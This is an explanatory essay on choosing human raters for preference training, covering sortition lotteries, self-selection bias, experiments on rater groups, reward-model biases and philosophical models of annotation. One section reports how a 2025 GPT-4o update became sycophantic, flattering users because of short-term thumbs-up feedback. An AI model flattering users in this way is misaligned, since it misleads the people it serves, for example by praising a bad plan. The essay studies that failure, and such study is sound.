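| Volunteers | Chance if every valid pair is equally likely | Chance under LEXIMIN |
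|---|---|---|
| Three younger women | 29% each | 25% each |
| Two older men | 43% each | 37.5% each |
| One older woman | 14% | 25% |
| One younger man | 14% | 25% |

LEXIMIN gives the odd pair a 25% chance of selection. If that chance were any higher, the three younger women would share less than 75% and could not all have 25%. The two older men also share 75%, which could be split into 50% and 25% without lowering the minimum. LEXIMIN then raises the lower of their two chances as far as possible, which gives them 37.5% each.

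A real assembly has too many possible panels to list. LEXIMIN builds a small collection of panels, adding whichever one would most improve volunteers' chances of selection, until no further panel helps. It then assigns each panel a probability, and the organisers draw one. For an assembly in Michigan, the organisers converted the probabilities into 1,000 numbered panels and drew three digits live, so volunteers could check their own chances.

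Flanigan and colleagues compared LEXIMIN with an older program on data from ten assemblies. In nine of them, the older program gave at least one volunteer almost no chance of being selected, usually someone with many characteristics that were common among the volunteers. One assembly had 1,727 volunteers for 110 seats, so the average chance of selection was 6.4%. The lowest chance any volunteer had was 2.6% under LEXIMIN and at most 0.03% under the older program.

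### Fair to volunteers, unfair to everyone else

LEXIMIN is fair to the people who volunteered, but not necessarily to the population. Someone's chance of a seat is the chance that they volunteer when invited multiplied by the chance that the lottery then picks them, so a more equal lottery doesn't correct for differences in who volunteers.

Quotas on age, gender and region don't correct an imbalance of opinion if supporters and opponents of a proposal are alike in those respects. As in the survey on medical advice from chatbots, if one side volunteers twice as readily as the other, it would take about two-thirds of the places even though the public is evenly split.

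A random draw from the whole population avoids this problem, even for groups that nobody thought to measure. Flanigan, Gölz and Procaccia give the example of people whose political identity was shaped by Bruce Springsteen's lyrics. A lottery among volunteers could represent them accurately only if they were as likely to volunteer as other people with the same quota characteristics. That may well be true of them, but it is much less plausible for people who distrust AI when the assembly is about AI.

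Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020) tried to correct for differences in people's willingness to volunteer in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*. If q is the chance that a person volunteers when invited, their algorithm makes that person's chance in the lottery proportional to 1/q. A volunteer with a q of 3% is then twice as likely to get a seat as a volunteer with a q of 6%, so both had the same overall chance when they were invited. Survey weighting follows the same principle when it counts someone who had a 1 in 10 chance of selection as ten people. Researchers know those chances in a probability sample, but here they have to estimate q.

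Organisers have data on the people who volunteered but usually know nothing about those who ignored the letter, so the researchers compared the volunteers with a general population survey. If graduates are more common among the volunteers than in the survey, they must be more likely to volunteer. The model estimates a person's chance of volunteering by multiplying a baseline chance by a factor for each of the person's characteristics, such as age group or education.

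They applied the model to Climate Assembly UK, a 2020 panel with 110 seats. Its invitations reached about 60,000 people, of whom 1,715 volunteered. According to the estimates, people were more likely to volunteer if they were highly educated, older, urban, male or not white. The lowest estimated q among the volunteers was 0.78%, compared with an average of 2.9%. Using these estimates, the algorithm gave every group the researchers checked an expected number of seats within one seat of the group's proportional share.

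The researchers also created an artificial population of 60 million in which their estimates were correct by construction. Their algorithm gave everyone in it a nearly equal overall chance of a seat. Under an older program, the chances ranged from less than half an equal share to 1.3 times that share. The correction therefore works if the model of volunteering is right, but this test couldn't show whether it is.

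Concern about climate change was the only characteristic directly about the assembly's subject, and no lottery could have balanced it. People who were "not at all concerned" should have had 6.5 of the 110 seats, but only four had volunteered. Flanigan and colleagues left climate concern out of their main analysis and said that the organisers should have sent many more invitations. The figures imply that about 0.1% of the unconcerned people who were invited volunteered, roughly a twenty-fifth of the average rate. A rater pool could easily have a similar gap, and a developer wouldn't find it without asking raters what they think of chatbots.

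### Training on a panel of 145 raters

*Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), is the most direct attempt to bring sortition into preference training. An earlier version describes the main experiment in detail. The researchers treated the raters in PRISM as volunteers and tried to turn them into a panel resembling American adults on seven characteristics.

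One scheme, Hard Panel, used a LEXIMIN lottery to draw a single panel of 145 people and trained only on their preference pairs. The other, Soft Panel, kept all 1,394 raters who had given usable preferences and weighted each by their chance of selection in the same lottery, so a rater with a 20% chance counted twice as much as one with a 10% chance. Neither scheme gave people more influence for having rated more.

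For comparison, they trained on the full pool without weights and on PRISM's own American subset. They used DPO on Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), none of which had been post-trained before.

The public constitution from Anthropic's experiment with 1,002 Americans served as the standard for comparing the models, because it didn't come from PRISM's raters. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each of the constitution's 75 clauses, and all five models answered all 3,000 questions. GPT-5.2 ranked the five answers to each question from best to worst, and did this five times with the answers shuffled. A model's score in the table is how many of the other four models it beat, on average.

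| Training data | Raters | Preference pairs | 1 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.33 | 2.39 | 2.46 |
| American subset | 230 | 9,541 | 2.17 | 2.15 | 2.12 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.88 | 1.88 | 2.01 |
| Full pool | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.93 |
| None | – | – | 1.78 | 1.74 | 1.49 |

The ranking was the same at every model size. In comparisons between the largest models, the judge preferred Hard Panel's answer to the full pool's answer 61.8% of the time, and Soft Panel's 52.0% of the time (95% confidence interval 50.6% to 53.4%).

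The researchers reported that the advantage of panels grew with model size. Soft Panel's lead over the full pool and Hard Panel's lead over the American subset did, but Hard Panel's lead over the full pool rose from 0.49 to 0.56 and then fell to 0.53 for the largest model. The largest model also came from an earlier release of Llama than the other two, so size wasn't the only difference between the models.

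### Explaining the small panel's lead

The panel's composition makes the obvious reading, that a representative panel taught the model values closer to the American public's, less convincing. Only 56 of its 145 members were in PRISM's American study, and 27 were in the British one. The researchers had applied American quotas to the whole pool because the Americans alone would have given them fewer people to choose from, so a Kenyan graduate could fill a place meant for an American graduate. The American subset lost to this mostly foreign panel in 57.6% of comparisons, which is odd if closeness to the American public was what mattered.

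The researchers' own proof raises a bigger problem. Let L be the average training error on one rater's pairs and π that rater's chance of being in a panel of k people. Training on a panel means reducing the average L of its members. Over many draws each rater appears in a share π of the panels, so

average over all panels of (1/k) Σ L (members only) = (1/k) Σ π × L (everyone)

Soft Panel reduces the right-hand side. It trains on the average of all the panels the lottery could have drawn, and it has the same demographic balance as those panels have on average. If balance explained Hard Panel's gain, Soft Panel should have had a similar one. But Soft Panel gained 2 points over an even split, while Hard Panel gained almost 12.

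Luck is one possible explanation, because the researchers drew only one panel, and a different 145 people might have produced a much better or worse model. The 61.8% has a confidence interval of 60.2% to 63.4%, but that interval accounts only for variation in the judge's rankings.

Dataset size is another possible explanation. The researchers trained every model for the same number of steps, which meant two passes through the full pool but about 20 through the Hard Panel data. Both small datasets beat both large ones at every model size, as one would expect if repetition helped. Because the small datasets had changed the models more, the researchers retrained the largest models with fewer steps to make the changes equal. The order stayed the same and the gaps shrank only a little. This counts against the idea that Hard Panel won because it changed the model more, but even the shorter run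 repeated each Hard Panel pair about 12 times, so repetition may still have helped.

A small panel may also contain less disagreement. In the full pool, raters with opposite tastes partly cancel each other out, but a panel of 145 may happen to lean one way and produce a more decisive model. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it is about what the models train on, and a model trained on an average won't necessarily behave like the average of many separately trained models.

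Comparing several panels with groups of 145 raters drawn without quotas would help separate these explanations. The earlier version has no such comparison. The researchers concluded in its abstract that representativeness should be built in when preferences are collected "rather than post hoc correction", but the experiment can't support that advice because they applied both schemes to ratings that PRISM had already gathered.

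Soft Panel used the same people as the full pool, so its small gain is easier to attribute to balance. But the researchers describe equalising the influence of frequent and occasional raters only for the two panels. If the full pool skipped this step, it could account for part of the 2-point gain.

A limitation of all these results is that one model, GPT-5.2, both wrote the questions and ranked the answers. Its five rankings for each question agreed fairly well, but the same model will repeat its biases each time. Most of the constitution's clauses were also fairly uncontroversial, so GPT-5.2 may have been rewarding answers for being better in general more than for reflecting American values.

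The ICML version adds tests with different weights and panel sizes and a second preference dataset, and it more cautiously describes the correction as "useful but dataset-dependent". Hard Panel still gives the best result on PRISM, but Soft Panel becomes more competitive where selecting a panel means discarding much higher-quality data. The best choice therefore depends partly on how useful the discarded ratings were, which a developer can't determine from demographic balance.

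### Simulating the missing people

If a group is missing altogether, a developer could have a language model play its members. Usually the prompt describes a person, such as a 60-year-old farmer without a degree, and asks the model to answer as that person would. Researchers already use simulated raters in experiments. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) combines PRISM with simulated annotators to demonstrate a system in which models of different people vote on answers as a jury. The demonstration shows that the software works, but not that the simulated people choose as real ones would.

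Eckman and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, one by Huaman Sun and colleagues and one by Matthias Orlikowski and colleagues, as finding that demographic prompts are less effective on subjective questions. The title of Sun and colleagues' paper calls the technique "not yet an effective approach" for simulating subjective judgements.

One reason may be that people who share many characteristics still differ widely in how much they agree with language models, as Wightman and colleagues found in Europe. A prompt that lists those characteristics can't capture the remaining differences. Models' own answers also leaned mostly secular and self-expressive in Meta's survey, so a model asked to play a traditional believer may not move far enough from those views.

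Small errors of this kind can matter. Suppose the pool has nobody from group 2, and the developer simulates its half of the country. Real members prefer answer A 20% of the time. If the simulated ones prefer it 35% of the time, the combined figure is

0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 35% = 52.5%

and the model learns to favour A, although only 45% of the country does. The simulation has to be accurate to within 10 points just to get the sign of the reward gap right.

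A developer can test a simulation by comparing its imitations of raters in the pool with their real choices. A good match would not show whether the simulation works for people who never joined. If a group has no members in the pool, the developer has no real choices to compare and would first have to recruit some of the people the simulation was meant to replace.

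## Does the choice of raters change the model?

The choice of raters changes a model only if people from different groups rate the same answers differently and training carries that difference into the model. Researchers have tested both steps in experiments, though mostly on small models. With commercial models, outsiders can only check which groups of people the finished model resembles. This evidence is correlational, and a resemblance may not come from the raters, because pretraining text, the raters' instructions, the form of the feedback and the training method also shape a model's answers.

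### Do groups rate differently?

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested both steps with one dataset. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person scored five chatbot responses for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which gave 27,375 ratings.

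Men rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants as 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. These percentages come from a regression for ordered scales, so they probably refer to odds. If so, when a woman has a 50% chance of rating a response above a given point on the toxicity scale, a similar man has a 45% chance. The researchers tested whether ratings on the five scales differed by gender, age, politics and ethnicity, and found significant differences in seven of the 20 combinations. Helpfulness ratings, for example, differed by age but not by gender or politics.

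People within each group also disagreed a lot. Their agreement on toxicity, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance), ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants, and was 0.38 among both women and men. A rater's gender or politics is therefore a poor guide to how they will rate a particular response, even though the groups' averages differ.

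In *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023) had 40 people judge the safety of each of 990 chatbot conversations, rather than the usual three to five. They drew on 96 raters in the United States and India. American raters agreed with one another more than Indian raters did. Women's ratings were similar to one another and significantly different from men's. Raters split almost evenly between "safe" and "unsafe" on about a quarter of the conversations, a disagreement that three to five raters could easily have missed.

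The 96 raters came from two recruitment pools. The paper's abstract mentions significant differences between annotation platforms, but the differences between the pools reported in its results section were not statistically significant. The study is therefore better evidence for the effect of a rater's country and gender than for the effect of vendor choice. Some of the disagreement also came from raters being inconsistent. Of the 19 people who took part again after four months, 11 contradicted their earlier answers at least ten times, and one of them did so 3,199 times.

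### Training on one group at a time

Ali and colleagues tested whether such differences affect a model by training separate models on ratings from contrasting groups, with the same number of ratings from each. They used DPO on seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then scored the trained models' answers.

| Ratings came from | Compared with ratings from | Difference in the trained models |
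|---|---|---|
| Liberals | Conservatives | 5.0 points more emotionally aware |
| White participants | Black participants | 4.7 points more emotionally aware |
| Women | Men | 3.4 points less toxic |

Within each comparison, the starting models, rating scale and training method were the same, so the difference must come from the ratings. This is the most direct experimental evidence that the choice of raters changes the model.

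The groups' values may not have caused the whole difference. Each participant saw only five of the 1,761 responses, and each response had about three raters on average, so women and men partly rated different responses. All seven models also learned from the same two sets of ratings. If the women's set happened to include some unusual judgements, all seven would reflect them, and a chance difference would look like a reliable effect. Training models on two random halves of the raters would show how large a difference chance alone can produce.

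The results also depend on whose standard the judge applies. Ali and colleagues describe the higher scores as improvements, and they report that GPT-4o-mini's judgments matched those of human experts 85% of the time. But Black and white participants scored the original responses differently for emotional awareness, so they seem to have different standards for it. Black users could find a model trained on Black participants' ratings more emotionally aware even if GPT-4o-mini gave it a lower score.

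Other features of the experiment make it hard to apply the figures to commercial models. All the prompts were about gender, which may have widened the gap between men and women. The responses came from a model without safety filtering, so the participants saw more toxic text than most users do. The experiment also compared pools made up entirely of one group, which hardly ever occur in practice. If the effect is proportional to the share of men in the pool, going from 80% men to an even split would reduce toxicity by 0.3 × 3.4, or about 1 point.

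The other experiments isolate the effect of the raters less well. The model trained on a public constitution was compared with a model trained on different written principles, and the groups in PRISM's simulation chose among models that had already been trained. In the sortition experiment, reweighting the same raters produced a model that won only 52% of comparisons.

### The same raters, handled differently

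Ali and colleagues also varied how they used the ratings while keeping the same raters. The figures below show how much this training reduced the models' toxicity.

| How the researchers combined the ratings | Reduction in toxicity (points) |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | 24.2 |
| Averaged the ratings of each response | 22.9 |
| Took a majority vote | 15.8 |
| Used one rater per response | 14.6 |
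| Used only unanimous ratings | 3.9 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than taking a majority vote did. That difference, 8.4 points, is more than twice the gap between the models trained on women's and men's ratings. Replacing the five-point scale with a yes-or-no scale made the reduction 4.4 points smaller, which is about the same as the effect of changing the group of raters. The training method mattered most. When the researchers trained for low toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 15.9 points, while GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, reduced it by only 2.0.

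Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement between raters is useful information and that developers should preserve it. But averaging the ratings, which hides disagreement by replacing them with a single number, did almost as well as keeping them all. Unlike a majority vote, an average still reflects the minority's ratings. If three people rate a response 1, 1 and 5 for toxicity, the majority vote gives 1, while the average rounds to 2.

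The amount of data probably explains part of the table too. Raters were unanimous on only about 15% of responses, so the models in the last row were trained on much less data. The table also shows only how far toxicity fell, so it can't show which method came closest to what the raters wanted. A method that made a model more cautious than most raters wanted would still look successful.

### How much comes from pretraining

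Another kind of experiment keeps the preference data the same and changes the model trained on it. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) built reward models on small versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, using the same preference pairs and settings. They then had each reward model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as a reply to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

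Some of the same researchers had earlier noticed a difference between two reward models that one developer had trained on the same data. The one based on Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", while the one based on Llama gave its highest scores to variants of "Freedom". The controlled experiment confirmed the pattern for whole lists of words. The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher, and the Gemma-based ones ranked words about relationships higher. The underlying language models showed the same contrast before any preference training.

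The gap between the two narrowed early in training and stayed roughly constant after about a third of the run. Reducing it substantially took around 100,000 preference pairs or more. Reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both others after that many pairs. So two developers could buy the same ratings from the same people and get reward models that score different values highly.

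A model's initial preferences can survive reinforcement learning even if the reward model is perfect, because training multiplies the model's existing odds by exp(gap/β). Suppose that 60% of raters prefer "Freedom" to "Love", a reward gap of +0.41, and that one model starts out choosing "Freedom" 80% of the time and another 20%. With the same β, training multiplies both models' odds by the same factor, so the first model still chooses "Freedom" more often than the second.

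| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 20% |
| After training with β at 1 | 86% | 27% |
| After training with β at 0.1 | Over 99% | 94% |

How much the choice of raters matters compared with pretraining depends on β, a setting the developer chooses. When β is 1, the two models end up on opposite sides of the question even though they were trained on feedback from the same raters. Lowering β to 0.1 makes training change the models much more, and both then side with the majority of raters.

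Christian and colleagues studied one-word answers and trained only small reward models, with 2 to 3 billion parameters. Commercial developers may also have enough data to outweigh much of what a reward model inherits from its base model, since Meta collected more than ten times as many comparisons for Llama 2. However, two reward models from another team still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 pairs, though that team's method deliberately preserves more of the base model. Pretraining can't explain the differences that Ali and colleagues found between groups, because they started from the same seven models each time.

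### Whose opinions finished models resemble

The best-known attempt to find traces of particular people in commercial models is OpinionQA. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, built it from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in Pew surveys, with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. They recorded the probability that each of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs assigned to each option, and compared these probabilities with the shares of people who chose it. For a question with N options, the score is

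match = 1 − distance / (N − 1)

The distance is the average number of steps answers must move along the scale to turn one set of shares into the other. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal" and the model always picks "a fair amount", the next of four options, the score is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. If the model always picks "not at all", at the far end, the score is 0.

The researchers reported that models trained with human feedback had shifted towards liberal, educated and wealthy Americans. Their scores for two OpenAI models, the first without such training and the second with it, show what this shift consisted of:

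| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |

The model trained with feedback matched every group less well, including the very liberal. It ended up closer to liberals than to conservatives because its match with conservatives fell further.

One reason for the general decline is that the later model's answers hardly varied. Santurkar and colleagues found that it gave answers approving of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time, so it can't closely match a group in which 80% approve of him. Strong optimisation can make a model's answers this uniform whoever the raters are.

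The shift towards educated people's opinions fits the high share of graduates among the InstructGPT raters who described themselves. But few of those raters were American, and OpinionQA compares models only with Americans, so it couldn't have shown whether the model had come to resemble its Filipino or Bangladeshi raters. Models with feedback training had often learned from example answers as well as ratings, and a before-and-after comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two. OpinionQA therefore shows a correlation between feedback training and certain opinions, and the raters are one possible cause.

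### Whose opinions reward models favour

Two studies from 2025 examined reward models directly, so their results don't include the effects of the reinforcement learning that follows. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) used seven openly available reward models to score the answer options for OpinionQA questions, then converted the rewards into percentages. These best matched the opinions of people from the American South and people with less formal education. People earning under $30,000 also ranked near the top. Santurkar and colleagues found nearly the reverse pattern in the language models they tested. The seven reward models ranked the groups in a fairly similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. Most of the data date from the third quarter of 2024.

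The ranking may depend more on how united the groups are than on what they believe. Republicans and Democrats both ranked near the bottom, as did the very conservative and the very liberal, while independents ranked much higher. A reward model that barely distinguishes between two options will give percentages close to 50–50, so it would score higher against divided groups than united ones. By OpinionQA's measure, a 50–50 split scores 0.95 against a group split 55–45 and 0.60 against one split 90–10, whichever option the group prefers.

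Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, avoided this problem by using real choices. They counted how often each of nine reward models preferred the same response as the PRISM participant who had rated the options. Agreement varied most by religion, ethnicity and location. For one model built on Mistral, agreement differed by 14.9 percentage points between the best- and worst-matched religious groups, compared with 1.9 points for gender. Some of that contrast is expected, because the gap between the highest and lowest groups tends to be larger when there are many groups, some of them small, than when there are two or three big ones. But the differences by religion were statistically significant for eight of the nine models.

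Li and colleagues suggest that these gaps arise because companies recruit raters unevenly around the world, and that gender gaps are smaller because the raters are more evenly divided by gender. This is conjecture, because they had no information about the raters behind the models. Two of the models started from the same Mistral base but had different gaps, so something after pretraining affects the gaps. It could be the raters, the prompts or another part of the training.

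The same researchers also had GPT-4o answer controversial questions as people from different groups, then scored the answers with reward models. Non-religious answers received higher rewards than those of any religious group, whereas atheists were among the worst-matched groups in Elle's study. The two studies used different reward models and methods, and GPT-4o may portray some groups less convincingly than others. We can't infer from either ranking who rated the reward models' training data until someone compares a reward model's leanings with a profile of its raters.

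### Why chatbots write "delve"

Chatbots use some words far more than people do, including "delve", "intricate" and "underscore". Some writers attribute this to raters in Africa, theorizing that such words are more common in their varieties of English. If they are right, the choice of raters has visibly affected the words chatbots use.

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, first checked when the words appear in training. They had two versions of Llama 3.2, one from before post-training and one from after, continue the first half of each of 9,853 summaries of medical papers published in 2020. "Underscore" was about 29 times as frequent in the post-trained version's continuations. "Nuanced" went from roughly one use in over two million words to more than a hundred. Of 32 words earlier researchers had singled out, 28 were more frequent after post-training.

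Pretraining text alone therefore doesn't account for the overuse. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ratings, because post-training also includes safety training and learning from example answers. Juzek and Ward argue that neither is known to cause overuse of particular words, so preference training is the most plausible explanation, though it remains unproven.

They then tested whether raters like the words. They recruited 400 people from countries such as Nigeria, Kenya and the Philippines, because technology companies often hire raters in poorer countries. About 90% lived in Africa. The participants compared pairs of summaries that were similar in length and content, one of which contained many more of the suspect words. The researchers removed nearly half the participants for carelessness. The rest chose the version with more of the words 52.4% of the time.

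Juzek and Ward report this preference as highly significant, but their evidence is weaker. Their main test treats all 4,039 choices as independent, although each participant made up to 20 of them. Their other analysis accounts for repeated choices, but it tests whether the share differs from zero instead of from 50%. Its published figures imply a margin of error of about plus or minus 3 percentage points, so the true share could be 50%.

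The results for individual words don't fully fit the theory. When the version with more suspect words included "nuanced", the word with the largest increase, participants chose that version only 46.6% of the time. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), which reports an earlier experiment by the same researchers, found that participants tended to prefer summaries without the suspect words when those words included "delve". People may have become wary of words they now associate with AI. If so, experiments today can't measure what raters preferred when "delve" first spread.

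A slight preference could still have a noticeable effect. A split of 52.4% to 47.6% corresponds to a reward gap of +0.10. With β at 0.1, a model that started out equally likely to write either version becomes about 2.6 times as likely to write the preferred one as the other.

Even a firm preference for these words wouldn't show that the raters' origin matters, because the experiment had no comparison group from a country such as Britain or the United States. People anywhere who skim unfamiliar text for pay may treat formal words as a sign of quality, in which case the preference comes from the task. Juzek and Ward leave this open. They also mention the raters' youth as a possible explanation, since most of the words were already becoming more common before chatbots existed. Companies' instructions could also have encouraged formal writing, but outsiders rarely see them. Showing the same pairs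 to people in Lagos and London, some in a hurry and some not, would separate the effect of origin from that of the task.

### Thumbs-up and flattery in GPT-4o

The 25 April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model more flattering to its users. The update changed too many things at once for us to isolate the effect of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but we can still separate some of the possible causes.

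Pretraining probably does not explain GPT-4o's sudden increase in flattery. The model had received five major updates since its launch, according to programmer Simon Willison's summary of OpenAI's account, and each update consists of further training on top of a pretrained model. OpenAI began to restore an earlier version on 28 April. The two versions probably shared the same pretrained model, in which case the extra flattery came from what OpenAI did after pretraining.

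The testers' instructions help explain why nobody stopped the release. According to the news article *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, OpenAI had told its testers to concentrate on tone and style and hadn't specifically asked them to look for flattery. Some testers said the model seemed slightly "off", but the company went ahead because users had responded well in A/B tests, in which some users get the new version while others keep the old one. With better instructions, the testers might have caught the flattery, though their instructions weren't what caused it.

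The form of the feedback may be a more direct cause of sycophancy. A user clicks the thumbs-up button moments after reading an answer, before finding out whether the advice was any good. Someone told that a bad business plan is brilliant may be delighted that day and regret it a month later, but the click records only the delight. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI gave much the same explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

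How OpenAI combined its reward signals mattered as well. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying that the thumbs signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The trouble came when the main reward signal lost influence. Suppose the main signal favours a candid answer by 0.5 and the thumbs signal favours a flattering one by 1.5. If the thumbs signal gets 10% of the weight, the candid answer leads by

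0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.30

If it gets 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.30. The same clicks from the same people can produce either kind of model.

If people who enjoy praise are also more willing to rate answers, the thumbs data exaggerated how much users in general want flattery. The A/B tests also favoured the new model, which counts somewhat against this explanation. Companies normally assign users to the two versions at random, so the results depend less on who volunteers an opinion.

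A perfectly representative sample of users might therefore have made the same mistake if OpenAI had asked them for the same quick reaction. To fix the problem, the company said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which changes what it asks users but doesn't address which users answer.

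## Must raters be representative, and of whom?

Developers can't work out which raters to choose just from evidence that the choice can change a model. OpenAI screened its InstructGPT contractors for agreement with its own researchers, and Anthropic picked crowdworkers who wrote interesting dialogues. Neither company was trying to recruit a representative sample of the public. Whether they should have tried depends on what raters are for, and the philosopher Steve Coyne distinguishes three possible purposes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*.

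### What raters are for

In Coyne's extension model, raters apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. Raters should answer as the designers would, and designers who disagree with a rating can overrule it. The developer should therefore recruit people who agree with its designers and drop those who keep disagreeing. Coyne thinks complaints about an unrepresentative pool are misplaced here, because one would expect people who judge like AI designers to resemble them.

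On the evidence model, a rating gives the designers a reason to change their minds about something. When a rating concerns a fact that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, such as the safe dose of a drug, raters need to be competent and to judge independently. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of being right, and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right about 98% of the time, but this falls to about 2% if each person has only a 40% chance. If all 101 consult the same chatbot, they are no more reliable than one person. This calculation, which applies Condorcet's jury theorem, doesn't require the 101 to resemble the public.

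A rating can also be evidence about what a community thinks, such as whether its members find a word offensive. Some people may be especially good at judging this, but the usual method is to ask a representative sample of its members.

American farm statistics relied first on informed judges and later on farmers' reports about their own farms, as Chasalow and Levy recount. In 1862 a farming magazine asked readers in every town to select a man of good judgement to estimate the local harvest, and the new Department of Agriculture soon adopted the method. It valued these reporters because they were better judges than the typical farmer. By the 1920s the estimates had proved inaccurate, partly because neighbours misled the reporters, and farmers began to report only on their own farms. It then mattered whether those farmers were typical, and the department eventually turned to probability sampling.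 Similarly, raters need good judgement to say whether most people would find a joke offensive, but they need to be representative if they are asked whether they find it offensive themselves.

In Coyne's authority model, the raters' choices bind the designers because of who the raters are. He compares them to a "mini-legislature", which can settle a dispute without claiming to have found the correct answer. A single rater has no such authority, but Coyne suggests that a group can acquire it if its members are a random or representative selection of the population and the designers have agreed to let it decide. The raters must be representative in this model because nobody elected them.

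| Purpose of the ratings | Whom to recruit | What disagreement usually means |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | People who judge as the designers do | A rater made a mistake |
| Give evidence about a fact | Competent, independent people | Someone is wrong about the fact |
| Give evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | The community is divided |
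| Exercise authority | A random or representative group whose decisions the designers accept | The group has a dispute to settle |

A developer can't combine extension with authority, because screening raters for agreement removes the independence on which their authority rests. Coyne warns that a company might advertise its ratings as the verdict of experts or the public while keeping control, and so appear less responsible for any harm. OpenAI's staff had the last word on the changes that came out of its public survey, so by Coyne's definition the respondents supplied evidence about opinion and did not exercise authority. (OpenAI was open about this.)

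### An answer about abortion law

Suppose a country allows abortion up to 14 weeks, and later if the pregnancy endangers the woman's health. A woman who is 16 weeks pregnant asks a chatbot whether she can still have an abortion and whether the law is fair. A rater has to choose the better of two answers. Answer A explains the limit and the exception correctly, then says the law is too strict. Answer B leaves out the exception, then sets out both sides of the moral question without choosing between them.

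Someone who picks B may not know about the exception, may think chatbots shouldn't take sides, or may oppose abortion. The preference pair doesn't record the reason. Vague instructions make this worse, because some raters will try to apply the company's policy and others their own convictions. Coyne recommends splitting such judgements into parts and recruiting separately for each. Applied to abortion, his approach suggests the following division:

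| Question | Purpose of the ratings | Whom to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Does the answer describe the law correctly? | Evidence about a fact | Lawyers who know the country's law |
| Do readers find its wording loaded, for example "unborn child" or "fetus"? | Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample of people in the country |
| Should the chatbot say whether the law is fair? | Authority or extension | A representative panel with a binding vote, or people who apply the developer's policy |
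| Is the tone too formal? | Extension | People trained in the developer's preferred style |

A representative sample could do harm on the legal question. If only 40% of adults know about the exception, and the rest prefer the answer that leaves it out, ratings from a perfectly representative sample will teach the model to mislead the woman. Lawyers would be better at judging the legal answer, but their training gives them no special right to decide whether a chatbot should take sides on abortion.

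The hardest questions to assign are those on which reasonable people persistently disagree and which no independent standard can settle. Coyne thinks either extension or authority can be appropriate for them. The case for extension is that a company has a legitimate interest in what its product says, and it's clear who is responsible if something goes wrong. The objection is that a few unelected employees then decide for everyone else. Coyne favours authority for political controversies, even when the facts are clear. His example is whether a model should say who won the 2020 American election or decline to answer.

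The need for representative raters depends largely on whether a chatbot is more like a newspaper, whose owner may choose its editorial line, or a public service. The newspaper comparison is more convincing if users can easily switch to a chatbot with a different line.

Splitting the task also costs more, and someone still has to decide how much weight to give a legal error relative to an unwelcome opinion. Coyne accepts that this decision raises the same choice between extension, evidence and authority.

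### Users, citizens or everyone

A call for representative raters leaves open whom they should represent. In *Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?*, the philosophers González Barman, Lohse and de Regt argue that choosing requires a value judgement. The choice can easily decide the result. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million adult users in each of two countries, one with 20 million adults and the other with 80 million. In the smaller country 70% of adults want the chatbot to stay neutral on abortion, compared with 30% in the larger one, and users in each country have the same views as other adults there. Support for neutrality is then 50% among users, 38% among all adults in the two countries and 70% among adults in the smaller country.

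A company can easily justify choosing raters who represent its users, since the model's answers affect them. But González Barman and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT's users are younger and better educated than society at large. If they are right, a pool of raters that matched the users perfectly would have the same imbalance.

A chatbot also affects people who never use it, such as tenants whose applications a landlord asks it to assess. Representing everyone affected would protect these tenants, but nobody has a list of everyone affected, and some have much more at stake than others. Hadfield and Konya say that a survey on adapting to climate change might reasonably weight countries by their vulnerability. A developer could likewise weight people by their stake in an answer. On abortion, however, people disagree about who has a stake, since many opponents of abortion would count the fetus.

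A country's adults are a more familiar choice, with good official statistics and an obvious link to democratic politics. This choice suits questions where laws and customs differ between countries. It works badly if a developer trains one model on American ratings and sells it everywhere, because Americans then influence the answers people get in Kenya.

If raters should represent the world's population, Kenyans and Americans count equally. González Barman and colleagues think a truly representative world panel is hardly feasible, because recruiters would need detailed knowledge of every region's population. Large countries would also have most of the influence. India and China alone have about a third of the world's people.

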